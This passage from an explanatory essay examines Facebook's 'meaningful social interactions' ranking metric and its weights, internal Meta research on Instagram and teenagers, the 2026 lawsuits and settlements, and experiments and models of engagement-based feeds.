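The quarrel among four people scores nearly twice as much as the photograph, although it drew 34 interactions and the photograph drew 100. If friends liked the photograph and only strangers responded to the quarrel, the quarrel would score 190 × 0.3 = 57, less than the photograph. But comments between friends earn full points even when they are insults.

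Jenna Burrell of the research institute Data & Society told Metz that the surveys seemed limited because they apparently did not ask about the content of posts or comments. Ethan Zuckerman, of the University of Massachusetts at Amherst, thought such a change needed "thousands of different ways of testing it". He also doubted that one idea of what Facebook is for suited every country, because people in Myanmar used it more for news than for connecting with friends. A Facebook spokeswoman replied that the company had run three tests of the scale at different strengths before launch. She denied that MSI was a "sea change", saying that the ranking had already used likes, comments and shares.

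### The measure of success and the ranking score

The points count what people have already done, so MSI can serve as a launch metric. Ranking happens before the user acts, so it relies on predictions. Mosseri, then head of the News Feed, said in his announcement that the software would predict which posts people might want to discuss with their friends and show those posts higher. If the usual weighted sum used the points and closeness multipliers as its weights, the feed should produce a high MSI total. The real ranking score included much more. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, reported for The Washington Post that Facebook could use over 10,000 signals in its predictions, and that its score even accounted for the strength of a user's internet connection. To encourage live video, the company also gave it a weight up to 600 times that of an ordinary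 post, which is not part of the MSI points.

Staff adjusted the measure and the ranking separately. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* (Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin) lists one note on filtering bullying and "engagement bait" out of the MSI metric and another on reducing the effect of angry reactions on ranking. The choice of metric can determine whether a ranking change appears to succeed in a test. For example, a change might remove 10,000 angry reactions and add 2,000 likes. The test would record a loss of 48,000 points if the metric still gave 5 points for an angry reaction and 1 for a like, but a gain of 2,000 if angry reactions counted for nothing.

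Demotions, which lower the scores of posts that Facebook's software classifies as harmful, also had little effect on posts with extremely high scores. An average post scored a few hundred, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few posts reached as much as a billion. Halving a score of 300 pushes a post far down the feed, but a post cut from a billion to half a billion still comes first. "Scary thought: civic demotions not working," an employee wrote.

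### The first results

When Facebook tested the new feed in August 2018, total time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted. Comments declined more slowly, and the number of daily users mostly rose. According to Metz, a research note of November 2019 called MSI "beneficial for most metrics" during 2018 and listed gains in daily users, revenue and time spent looking at the News Feed. Both findings about time may be right, since people can spend longer in the feed and less time on Facebook overall, for instance by watching fewer videos elsewhere in the app. Either way, the company lost little from a change it had presented as a sacrifice.

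MSI was a target for the feed, but Facebook gave priority to daily users and sessions (the number of times people open Facebook), and it weakened MSI where it lost users. In April 2018 staff found that MSI was reducing the number of people in India who used Facebook daily on Android phones, and proposed recommending more video to make up the loss. By the end of September they had identified 11 countries for a "more balanced strategy" that combined MSI with video, the kind of content Zuckerberg had called less good for people. In early 2019 the ranking team decided that raising MSI no longer helped to increase sessions.

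Users were less pleased than one would guess from the usage figures. Data scientists surveyed them repeatedly in the summer of 2018, and many thought the quality of their feeds had declined. Hagey and Horwitz do not say how many people answered, or whether a group still on the old ranking gave better ratings, so the surveys are weaker evidence than the August tests. Staff also found that people considered posts from close connections more trustworthy and meaningful than those from distant acquaintances. According to the Journal, the rewards for comments and reshares outweighed that benefit. The closeness multipliers seem to have worked as the company hoped, and the points for activity caused the problems.

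In a May 2018 presentation called "Is Ranking Good?", a Facebook employee accepted that use of the site fell as soon as the company turned ranking off, but argued that ranking had changed what friendship on the site meant. Ranking hides posts from people with whom a user has little in common, so accepting a new friend has no drawback. Lists of friends then grow, people share fewer personal things with a larger and looser audience, and bad content spreads further. Other employees disagreed in the comments. If the argument is right, a better ranking formula could not by itself have restored the original posts that Facebook wanted back.

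### Publishers and political parties

In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, chief executive of BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official to complain that the new system rewarded divisive posts. His example was "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race or attacking BuzzFeed for publishing it. If all the comments came from strangers and were long enough to earn 30 points each, the comments alone would have been worth 16,000 × 30 × 0.3 = 144,000 points. Peretti wrote that his staff felt pressure "to make bad content or underperform". He had an interest in the outcome, since BuzzFeed's traffic had dropped 13% in the first half of the year.

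In a November 2018 memo titled "Does Facebook reward outrage?", a Facebook researcher reported that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments beneath them were more negative. The same pattern held at 13 other popular publishers. This was a correlation, and upsetting news might attract both clicks and angry comments regardless of the ranking, but publishers could act on the pattern whatever its cause. The researcher expected some to choose profit over their audience's well-being and compared the feed to fast food, whose short-term benefits would not outweigh its long-term harm. News outlets were tempted to use outrage before Facebook changed its formula, and Wolfe (2021) argued in the magazine Reason that the company's critics also exploited it for clicks.

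In April 2019, Facebook researchers who had visited the European Union reported what political parties there had told them. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half positive and half negative to 80% negative, and attributed this to the change in the algorithm. Polish parties described a "social civil war" online, according to the Post's report, carried by Stars and Stripes (2021). In Spain, parties said that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. They said they tried not to make such attacks, "but ultimately 'you use what works'". The researchers had heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India.

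This evidence comes from interviews. The 80% figure is a party's estimate of its own conduct, and a party that has started publishing more attacks has reason to blame the software. Spain was also in a bitter dispute over Catalan independence, which would have produced insults under any formula. The interviews are more convincing about incentives. Parties in several countries independently told Facebook that posts about policy had stopped reaching people while attacks still did, and that they had changed what they published as a result. In the model of proxies described earlier, this corresponds to producers raising *e*. An ordinary A/B test would miss this effect because the same angrier posts reach both groups.

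Outside researchers looked for the effect in American data. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* describes a study in which Republican party pages began to outperform Democratic ones towards the end of 2018, although Democrats posted more often. The researchers said they could not identify the cause without seeing the algorithm. Republicans complained of the opposite. In June 2018, party officials and Brad Parscale, who had run Donald Trump's digital campaign in 2016, met Facebook executives. Parscale thought Facebook used the word "healthy" as a cover for suppressing conservative video.

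Andy Stone, a Facebook spokesman, denied that a ranking change was "the source of the world's divisions" and noted that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. His answer did not refute the internal researchers' narrower claim that the company was rewarding the worst content publishers and political parties could produce by giving it more reach.

### Reshares and "downstream MSI"

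Facebook's integrity staff worried most about reshares. In internal memos, researchers described misinformation, toxicity and violent content as "inordinately prevalent" among reshares. In April 2019 a data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", posts that reach a viewer who is neither a friend nor a follower of the original poster. He wrote that harmful material could spread widely before Facebook could catch it. He also wrote that political operatives and publishers had told the company they relied more on negativity because the new ranking favoured reshares.

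Data scientists later traced part of the problem to "downstream MSI", a prediction in the ranking score. The score counted the interactions Facebook expected from the viewer, plus the comments and shares it expected further down the chain of reshares. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a photograph of a friend's baby is predicted to earn 0.8 points from the viewer and 0.1 from later reshares, while a rumour about a vaccine is predicted to earn 0.5 from the viewer and 1.2 from later reshares. The rumour ranks higher, by 1.7 to 0.9. Without the downstream part, the photograph ranks higher, by 0.8 to 0.5. Downstream MSI therefore led the feed to show people posts they cared less about because those posts were expected to spread.

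In early tests, reducing downstream MSI for civic and health posts cut the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, then proposed extending the change to other subjects. After briefing Zuckerberg, she wrote to colleagues in April that "Mark doesn't think we could go broad". She said he was willing to test the idea, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

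That condition was close to a refusal. The downstream prediction was meant to find posts that would get comments and reshares, which MSI counted, so removing it from all posts would almost certainly lower MSI, whatever it did for users. Two years earlier, Facebook had used MSI as a proxy for conversations that were good for people. When evidence emerged that part of MSI was doing harm, the company still used MSI to decide how to respond.

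The narrower fix applied only to posts that Facebook's software recognised as civic or health-related, so a vaccine rumour that the software missed kept its 1.7 points. In an internal note, *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, Facebook staff wrote that the software recognised civic posts poorly in many countries at risk of violence. They planned a month-long test in most of the highest-risk countries outside the United States. For one group of users, the ranking would not use downstream MSI for any post. A second group would see fewer posts that had passed through two or more reshares, a measure that Facebook had already used in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia and found effective against inflammatory content. For a third group, the feed would slow down posts that were moving quickly along the reshare chain. Each group, and a comparison group, would contain 1% of users. Staff would measure inflammatory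 content and misinformation, but even in a test of emergency measures for countries in crisis, they also had to report the effect on "core growth metrics like MSI and Sessions".

### The angry reaction

Facebook introduced five emoji reactions beside the like button ("love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry"), and from 2017 its ranking counted each as five likes. Facebook reasoned that choosing an emoji took an extra step and showed a stronger feeling. It told Mashable that year that reactions counted "a little more than likes". A screenshot in Nieman Lab (2021) shows a staff member asking colleagues whether the weighting would fill the feed with more controversial than agreeable posts, and another replying, "It's possible." Zuckerberg once suggested in a public reply that people could use "angry" to show that they disliked something, although this would bring them more of the same.

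In 2019, data scientists found that angry reactions were "much more frequent" on misinformation, toxic political posts, low-quality news and anti-vaccine content. This does not prove that the reactions caused those posts to spread, and some staff defended anger as a core emotion that a protest movement against a corrupt regime might need. Angry reactions were also much less common than likes and "loves". In a 2020 document, Facebook counted 429 million angry reactions a week, compared with 11 billion loves and 63 billion likes. At 5 points each, angry reactions would have contributed about 2% of the points from these three actions. The weight therefore had little effect on the average feed. It had the most effect on the small set of posts where anger was concentrated, which included much of the material that integrity staff were trying to suppress.

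Facebook reduced the weight in steps. The table applies each weight to the political post from the earlier example, with likes kept at 1 point and long comments at 30.

| When | Points for an angry reaction | Score of the political post |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 190 |
| 2018 | 4 | 180 |
| 2020, first cut | 1.5 | 155 |
| From about October 2020 | 0 | 140 |

The post still scores higher than the photograph with 100 likes at every step, because its four comments alone are worth 120 points. Critics and journalists focused on the angry emoji, but the high weight on comments would have kept most quarrels near the top of the feed without it.

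The delay had several causes. In April 2019 Facebook began to demote posts with an unusually large share of angry reactions. By July, staff were proposing to count several reactions the same as a like or not at all, which they considered easier to defend than trying to detect toxic comments. At the last minute the company dropped the plan to apply the measures worldwide. "The voice of caution won out," a staff member wrote, explaining that managers had preferred not to distinguish between emotions. This suggests that managers were motivated more by fear of appearing to take sides than by fear of losing engagement. Staff raised the idea again later in the year, without success.

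In 2020, research showing that people consistently disliked getting angry reactions on their own posts changed minds at Facebook. Metz reports that staff still asked the communications department whether valuing the angry reaction at zero or half a point would be "more externally defendable". Facebook chose zero, raised the value of "love" and "sad" to two likes each, and stopped counting single-character comments, which people had used to push posts up the feed.

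Company data scientists then found that users saw less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less graphic violence, and that their activity on Facebook was unaffected. Facebook had changed other weights in the same revision, so the change to the angry reaction's weight may not account for the whole improvement. But the result undercuts the idea that every such fix costs the company money, since Facebook found that it had gained nothing from a harmful setting it had kept for three years.

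### The "bad for the world" experiments

Facebook separately asked users whether particular posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". Posts that reached many people were more likely to be rated bad. Engineers trained a model to predict which posts users would rate as bad and used it to rank those posts lower in the feed. They reported the results to colleagues in November 2020 under the title "P(Bad for the World)", where P stands for probability. The New York Times article *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) described the results.

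With the first version, people saw fewer objectionable posts but also opened Facebook less often. "The results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions," the team wrote. They then tried a second version that demoted more posts, but less strongly. It left more objectionable material in the feed than the first had, but did not reduce sessions or time spent. Facebook approved the second version.

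This is the clearest case in the documents of engagement setting the limit on a safety measure. The team already had a signal based on users' own judgement, but it still had to find by experiment how strongly it could demote posts without reducing visits. Joe Osborne, a Facebook spokesman, replied that the company never made a News Feed change "solely" because of its effect on time spent, and that the Times's sources had no power over such decisions. The word "solely" leaves open the possibility that the effect on visits was decisive among several considerations.

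Facebook employees proposed notifying people who had interacted with false news and demoting "hate bait", posts that provoke many hateful comments without breaking the rules themselves. Two people with knowledge of the discussions told the Times that policy executives blocked the notifications and limited the demotions to Facebook groups because both would mainly have affected right-wing users or publishers. Guy Rosen, who ran the integrity division, disputed this. He said that the notifications had not worked as well as hoped, and that hostile commenters could use the hate-bait measure to damage pages they disliked.

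Facebook accepted stronger measures for a few weeks. After the November 2020 presidential election, as false claims of fraud spread, Zuckerberg agreed to give more weight to the company's private scores for the quality of news publishers. Mainstream outlets became much more visible, and partisan pages became less visible. Employees asked whether the "nicer news feed" could stay, but Rosen said there had never been a plan to make the changes permanent.

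### Political content and the feed since 2021

After supporters of Donald Trump attacked the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, Facebook cut the maximum weight on live video from 600 to 60. Staff had already linked the high figure to the "ultra-rapid virality" of several poor videos. In August, after user surveys had shown a desire for less politics, Facebook said it was expanding tests that put less emphasis on how likely people were to comment on or share political posts. Lars Backstrom, the engineering vice president in charge of ranking, said that for sensitive subjects such as politics the downsides of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits. The tests resembled the change Stepanov had proposed almost a year and a half earlier, but covered only political content.

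Facebook never accepted that the objective itself had been wrong. Backstrom said that people would exploit "any optimization" and that the integrity team existed to deal with this. Zuckerberg called the coverage a coordinated effort to use leaked documents selectively and "paint a false picture of our company", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Does Facebook reward outrage*. In a news story linked by the Brazilian newsletter Canal Meio, another spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that the goal of MSI "remains unchanged" while its formula is continually updated.

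Facebook did not publish its weights, and the leaked documents end in 2021, so evidence of later changes comes mainly from what happened to particular kinds of post. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) uses nearly a decade of data on how users reacted to news. It compares the decline in reactions with a series of company decisions, starting with the demotion of publishers in 2018 and followed by cuts to civic content and an end to recommendations of political groups. The decline is indirect evidence, since people may also have lost interest in news. In January 2025 Meta partly reversed course, announcing that it would again treat political posts from the people and pages a user follows more like other posts and rank them using signals such as likes and views.

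## Instagram: research on teenagers and the 2026 trials

The documents Frances Haugen took from Facebook also covered Instagram, which the company, now called Meta, bought in 2012. Nineteen of the internal studies dealt mainly with teenagers. By 2026, states, school districts and thousands of families were citing such research in court as proof that Meta knew its product harmed young people. How strongly the studies support that claim depends on whom Meta asked and what it asked them.

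*Case Study on Online Youth Harms* (2023), a discussion paper from Harvard Kennedy School, sets out the method behind each study. These five are among the most relevant:

| Study | Who took part | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| July 2018 | 20,000 US Facebook users, whose answers Meta matched to a month of their activity | 3.1% had serious problems with sleep, work or relationships that they blamed on Facebook (4–6% of teenagers and young adults) |
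| October 2019 | 2,503 people in the UK, plus focus groups of troubled 13- to 17-year-olds in Los Angeles and London | One in five teenagers had thought about suicide or self-injury, but most said Instagram was good for their mental health |
| November 2019 | 22,410 Instagram users in six countries, aged 13 and over | Instagram made body issues worse for one in three teenage girls who had them |
| April 2020 | 36,000 teenagers in the US, UK and India | 37% of girls often felt worse about their appearance because of other people's posts |
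| February 2021 | 50,590 people in 10 countries | 48% of teenage girls often or always compared their appearance with other people's |

### Self-reports and their denominators

The "one in three" finding comes from a November 2019 survey that Meta called "Hard Life Moments". Staff asked people about 23 topics, from work stress to loneliness, and for some of these also asked how Instagram affected the experience. The figure is a share of only the girls who already felt bad about their bodies. If 400 of every 1,000 girls on Instagram felt that way, a third of them would be about 133 girls, or 13% of the total.

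Facebook made this objection after The Wall Street Journal published the figure in September 2021. It added that for 11 of the 12 problems in the results, all except body image, more of the girls who had the problem said Instagram made it better than said it made it worse. Facebook was right about the denominator. But the rest of its reply also relied on the girls' own judgments of Instagram's effect, and a girl who thinks Instagram eased her loneliness may be as mistaken as one who thinks it worsened her body image.

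Haugen's lawyers told the Securities and Exchange Commission that 13.5% of teenage girls on Instagram said the app made thoughts of suicide and self-injury worse, but it is unclear whether that is a share of all girls or only of those who had such thoughts. If it is a share of all girls, it equals 135 in every 1,000. If it is a share of those who had such thoughts, and one in five girls had them, as in the October 2019 study, it equals 27 in every 1,000. The smaller number is more likely if the figure came from the same set of questions as the finding on body image. Even that would be a very large number of girls on an app of Instagram's size.

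The survey of 50,590 people does not have this problem, because its percentages cover everyone who answered. Among all users, 33% often or always compared their appearance with other people's, and 26% often or always saw posts that made them feel worse about their bodies. Among teenage girls, 37% often or always saw such posts, and 34% felt a lot of or extreme pressure to look perfect. Staff then examined which subjects went with these feelings. Fashion, beauty, relationships and images that emphasised women's bodies made up about a quarter of what people saw on Instagram and a third of what teenage girls saw. The comparisons came mostly from popular accounts, and teenage girls saw five posts from those accounts for every post from a friend.

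These surveys cannot show that Instagram caused the unhappiness, because girls who are unhappy with their bodies may look at more fashion posts, and people often misjudge what has affected their mood. The surveys did give Meta a good idea of which users and subjects to investigate. A separate internal note is more direct evidence about the ranking system. According to the note, people who sought out content about eating disorders were shown more of it over time, as will happen with a recommender that learns from behaviour unless staff prevent it.

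Outside researchers disagree about whether social media harms adolescents. The Harvard paper cites teams at Oxford, the University of California, Irvine, Stanford and the UK's Medical Research Council that found little evidence of a link between social media use and poor mental health. *Mountains of Evidence*, a post on the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt's newsletter After Babel, announced a catalogue of 31 internal Meta studies and argued that, together with other research, they show such harm.

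### Project Mercury

In 2020 Meta ran an experiment, called Project Mercury, that could separate cause from correlation. Its scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen to measure the effects of deactivating an account. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, according to internal documents quoted in The Jakarta Post's *Meta shut down internal research into mental health effects* (2025). School districts suing Meta, which had included the documents in a court filing, said that Meta then cancelled further work and told staff that the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted the result.

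That objection has some force, because people who leave Facebook know that they have left, and researchers cannot give them a placebo. If participants had spent years hearing that Facebook was bad for them, some would have expected to feel better and said that they did. HackerNoon's *Meta accused of burying research that linked Facebook usage to teen depression* reported that Meta publicly said it stopped the study because its method was flawed, while a member of staff privately insisted the evidence was valid. But Meta could have foreseen the problem of expectation and designed a better test. It could have changed people's feeds without telling them and surveyed their mood, as it did for other purposes.

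A published experiment from the same year found an effect in the same direction as Mercury's, though a small one. Guess, Kim and colleagues, a team of academics working with Meta staff, studied nearly 20,000 Facebook users and 15,500 Instagram users, according to Northeastern University, where one of the team works. One group deactivated their accounts for the six weeks before the 2020 US election. The comparison group deactivated only for the first of those weeks, so that leaving could not by itself explain a difference at the end.

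People who left Facebook for six weeks scored 0.060 standard deviations higher on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety. The gain for Instagram was 0.041. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.060 moves someone from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd.

An average this small could mean that nearly everyone benefits slightly from leaving, or that a few people benefit greatly and most not at all. It also measures what happens when one person leaves while their friends stay. A teenager who quits alone may miss invitations and conversations, so the average may understate the benefit of a whole school quitting together. Mercury's reported finding is also limited as evidence about Instagram and teenagers, because it concerned people in general who gave up Facebook.

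Plaintiffs have also emphasized a chat in which Shayli Jimenez, a senior Meta researcher, wrote "IG is a drug" and a colleague answered that they were "basically pushers". Jimenez testified that the remarks were sarcastic, according to Briefly's *Meta allegedly buried internal research on social media harms*. Even if they were sincere, they are much weaker evidence than the experiment.

### When a safety change cost use

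Meta had a commercial interest in teenagers' influence on their households as well as in the time they spent on the app. Its researchers followed 18 families in 12 American cities for six months and found that teenagers were often the reason other members of the household joined Instagram. They concluded that one person could affect whether the rest signed up and stayed.

Time spent was also an explicit goal in earlier years. At the Los Angeles trial in February 2026, the plaintiff's lawyer showed Zuckerberg emails from 2014 and 2015 in which Zuckerberg aimed to raise the time people spent on the app by more than 10%. He answered that the company had since changed its approach. Arturo Béjar's testimony about reviews and pay, described earlier, suggests that time spent still mattered to staff after it stopped being a stated goal.

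Project Daisy is the best-documented case of a safety change that reduced use. Many teenagers had told Meta they worried about how few likes their posts would get, so the team built a version of Instagram that hid the number of likes on other people's posts. Meta gave it to 12% of Instagram's monthly users from 14 November to 25 December 2019. These users cared less about likes and reported good effects on themselves and others. A later internal survey found a 2% reduction in negative social comparison.

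Revenue fell by 1.0%, with a margin of error of ±0.9 percentage points, and clicks on advertisements fell by 0.9%. Daily users, sessions and time spent also fell across all users, but the declines in these three measures were not statistically significant among teenagers.

The research team tentatively recommended launching the feature in March 2020, calling it "a judgment call" and citing the enthusiasm of policymakers, journalists and academics. A later document gave two options, to launch the change with adjustments or to block it because it had failed commercial metrics, including revenue targets. Instagram released the feature in May 2021, 14 months after the team's proposed date, and left it off by default.

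Both the benefit and the cost were small. Some users disliked losing a quick guide to which posts were worth reading, and Meta gave this as its reason for letting people choose. But a setting that is off by default does little for a teenager who never opens the settings menu. Meta also dropped the Facebook version, although teenagers there had responded much as they had on Instagram. Older users had gained little, and teenagers made up only about 5% of Facebook's users, so a decision based on the average user gave the benefit to teenagers almost no weight.

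George Volichenko, a former Meta data scientist, told jurors in 2026 that Meta had forbidden his team to make safety settings the default for teenagers because it feared teenagers would spend less time on the app. The project's stated goal was to reduce that time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *What Meta's $17-billion settlement revealed about the harms of social media* (2026). According to the Harvard paper, which relies on reporting by CNN, Zuckerberg rejected a 2019 proposal to disable beauty filters, although several senior executives, including the head of Instagram, supported it.

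Meta's witnesses disputed that safety and profit conflict. The executive in charge of Instagram's algorithm testified in Tennessee that protecting children also protects the company's earnings, according to Law360's *Instagram Algorithm Czar Tells Jury Safety Helps Profits*. This may be true over several years, since parents can take a phone away and regulators can impose fines. Facebook's test of fewer notifications supports it, because use fell at first and later rose. Project Daisy shows why the argument is hard to rely on. The team had a six-week measurement of what the change cost, but no comparable measurement of what it might earn by 2026.

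### Which harms Meta counted

In its public reports, Meta measured harm by "prevalence", which covers content that breaks its rules. Béjar testified that the harm his team found was 100 to 400 times what prevalence accounted for. One reason is that Meta's rules allow much of what distresses people. Béjar gave the example of a violent video that cuts off just before the worst moment.

Prevalence can also look tiny because it counts views, while a survey counts people. Suppose that 5 in every 10,000 views are of content that breaks the rules, and that a teenager sees 1,000 posts a week. The chance of seeing at least one such post in the week is

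1 − (1 − 0.0005)^1000 ≈ 0.39

A prevalence of 0.05% would then mean that 39% of teenagers saw prohibited content every week. Both numbers would be accurate, but a parent would learn far more from the second. Part of Béjar's ratio may therefore reflect this difference in method rather than harm that Meta had missed.

In July 2023, Francesco Fogu, Instagram's director of product design, complained in an internal chat that lawyers had removed figures on teenagers' exposure to suicide, self-injury and eating-disorder content from a presentation to senior managers. He said the lawyers were concerned that those managers might later have to testify about the figures. Fogu thought the data "could change the outcome of the discussion".

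### Suing over design

For years, suing companies over these harms was difficult in the United States. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post. A parent who sues because Instagram showed a child a harmful video will usually lose, because another user made the video. The First Amendment's protection of free speech gives companies a second defence.

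The plaintiffs in the 2026 cases blame features that Meta and its rivals built, such as endless feeds, autoplaying videos, notifications and visible like counts. NPR's *'Profits won.' The child safety trial against Meta kicks off* (2026) describes the states' claim that Meta designed Facebook and Instagram to keep young people scrolling because this raised revenue. A federal appeals court had accepted similar reasoning in 2021 in *Lemmon v. Snap*, in which the parents of boys who died in a high-speed car crash blamed a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed. The court let the suit proceed because Snap had designed the filter itself and the claim did not depend on anything a user had posted. Families suing OpenAI over ChatGPT have also alleged defective design.

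States can also sue under laws against deceiving consumers. If a company tells parents that its app is safe while its research suggests otherwise, Section 230 does not protect that statement, because the law covers only what other people say. Internal research matters greatly in these cases because it shows what the company knew when it made the statement.

### Los Angeles and New Mexico

The first design case to reach a jury concerned a young woman known as K.G.M. On 25 March 2026 jurors in Los Angeles found Meta and YouTube negligent and held them liable for her depression and anxiety. They awarded her $6 million and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube. Snap and TikTok had settled before the trial.

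The defence concentrated on causation. Meta's lawyers argued that K.G.M.'s troubles came from a difficult home life and that she would have had them without Instagram. Under California law a plaintiff needs to show only that the defendant's negligence was a substantial factor in the harm, so jurors could accept that her home life had hurt her and still find against the companies. The surveys and deactivation experiments describe groups of people, so they could not show whether Instagram had harmed her. The jury heard her history in detail but could not know how she would have fared without the apps.

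In June the judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). Meta appealed in July, challenging the finding that it had designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026). Google had also said it would appeal.

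New Mexico won a larger sum that March, when a jury found that Meta had misled consumers about the safety of its platforms and ordered it to pay $375 million for thousands of separate violations. On 6 August a judge found that Meta had also created a public nuisance, meaning harm to the community as a whole, and added $567 million. Boston 25 News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* lists the changes he ordered, which include warnings on the platforms, restrictions on AI chatbots and a limit of 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day, for users under 18. Meta disagreed with the verdict.

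In October a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay a further $25 billion in a separate case, by far the largest penalty of the year. The jury in that case had found that Meta misled Facebook users about data privacy and its handling of hate speech, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026). Meta said it would appeal.

### The federal trial and the settlements

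A federal trial opened in Oakland, California, on 18 August 2026. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey accused Meta of breaking their consumer protection laws. They and 25 other states also accused it of collecting data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. Paul Schmidt, a lawyer for Meta, told the eight-member advisory jury that the states had taken research and remarks out of context. He said Meta had studied people who struggled with social media because it wanted to help them. Meta had also argued that it could not have misled anyone about addiction, since psychiatrists do not recognise "social media addiction" as a condition.

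Meta settled on 26 August, before the jury could decide between these accounts. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, had begun testifying the day before, and Zuckerberg had not yet appeared. The settlement also ended a Tennessee trial that had begun in July. Meta denied wrongdoing. According to court papers cited in *Meta reaches $16.68B settlement over social media harms to children*, Meta will pay at most $16.68 billion. Other reports put the total at $17 billion or as much as $18 billion, and they differ on how many states and territories took part. Florida refused to join because its attorney general thought the terms were too weak.

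Meta will pay the settlement over 10 years. It said it would release about 30%, or $5.3 billion, only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar safety measures and together pay the same amount, according to The Korea Times' *Meta reaches $17 bil. settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). This condition protects Meta from losing teenagers to rivals that have no time limits. Meta's revenue in 2025 was $201 billion, so $17 billion over a decade averages less than 1% of that per year. Its shares rose 4.4% in premarket trading.

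The settlement's changes to the product may hurt Meta more than the payment. Associated Press' *Meta Reaches $17B Settlement With States Over Teen Social Media Addiction* (2026) describes a hard daily time limit for children, enforced pauses, no push notifications during school hours on weekdays, age checks, and limits on features such as like counts. An independent auditor will assess whether the measures work. Meta had been reluctant to hide like counts voluntarily, but agreed to limit them almost seven years after Project Daisy.

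Later cases also ended without verdicts. R.K.C., the plaintiff in the second Los Angeles case, settled with Snap, TikTok and YouTube and then dropped the claims against Meta, according to The Straits Times' *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (2026). In the next case, two teenagers settled with all four companies. Snap settled last, on 2 November, two days before opening statements. *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (Jones, 2026) reported that lawyers expect the next test trials to begin in March 2027. The first school district chosen for trial, in Kentucky, had also settled with all of the companies.

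Meta paid two teenagers a combined $7 million to settle their cases, according to unnamed sources in a Bloomberg report that Morris relays in *Meta reportedly paid 2 teens a combined $7 million*. That is an average of $3.5 million each, close to Meta's share of the K.G.M. verdict. About 9,800 cases remained, some 2,000 of them from school districts. Test cases are not typical of the rest, so multiplying that average by the number of remaining cases would not give a reliable estimate of Meta's total cost. Because of the settlements, no second jury in Los Angeles has tested the design theory, and fewer internal documents have become public than if the cases had gone to trial.

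### Objections on grounds of free speech

Some legal scholars think that suits over design are in effect suits over content. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, has long made this case. On this view, autoplay holds people only because of the videos, which other users made and the law protects. Few teenagers would stay up late if it played only weather maps. A company that fears liability will also remove lawful material about sex, illness or depression, some of which helps teenagers, because it cannot predict which posts a jury will call addictive. Remedies such as time limits would also restrict access to lawful speech, and a service may have to check adults' ages to identify children.

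The argument is weaker for features such as late-night notifications, which can wake a child whatever their content and which a company can stop sending without judging any post. Much of the August settlement concerns features of this kind. The argument is stronger for ranking, because choosing which post comes next resembles the work of a newspaper editor.

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about state laws on content moderation, the US Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about its feed as protected expression when they apply the platform's own content standards. The majority left open whether this protection covers feeds that respond only to user behavior. A company that demotes harmful posts, as YouTube has done since 2019, therefore has a stronger claim to be acting as an editor than one that ranks purely by predicted engagement. Instagram both demotes harmful posts and ranks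 by predicted engagement, and a jury's award does not separate harm attributed to ranking from harm attributed to features such as notifications. A higher court could decide on Meta's appeal whether such a verdict can stand.

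## Experiments on feeds ranked by engagement

Experimenters can isolate the effect of ranking by changing which posts randomly chosen people see while leaving the rest of the product the same. Academics have run several such experiments since 2020, one in cooperation with Meta and others without any platform's help. They tested whether ranking by engagement changes what people see, and whether it also changes their politics or mood.

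### Why longer use need not mean greater benefit

YouTube and Facebook defended their metrics by arguing that people do more of what they value. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) examines this assumption with a mathematical model, in which a company wants only to make its users happy but can observe only what they do. The paper compares the company to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may be hoping that the host will move the bowl out of reach.

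Each user in the model has two selves. The reflective self compares the benefit of another item with the benefit of doing something else. The impulsive self reacts only to the current item, and if the item appeals to it, the user moves on to the next one before the reflective self can object. Four quantities decide what happens:

- v is the average benefit of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested.
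- W is the benefit the user would get from spending the same time elsewhere.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- p is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness".

On average the reflective self wants 1/(1 − q) items and gains v − W from each. After that, the user stays until an item fails to hook the impulsive self, which takes another p/(1 − p) items on average. These extra items bring no benefit and cost W each. Therefore

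expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net benefit would be negative, the user does not visit at all.

Suppose W = 1, v = 1.5 and q = 0.8. The reflective self wants five items and gains 0.5 from each. The company then makes its items more moreish and changes nothing else.

| Chance that an item hooks the impulsive self | Items per session | Net benefit to the user |
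|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 1/2 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 2/3 | 7 | 0.5 |
| 3/4 | 0 (a visit would last 8) | 0 (a visit would bring −0.5) |

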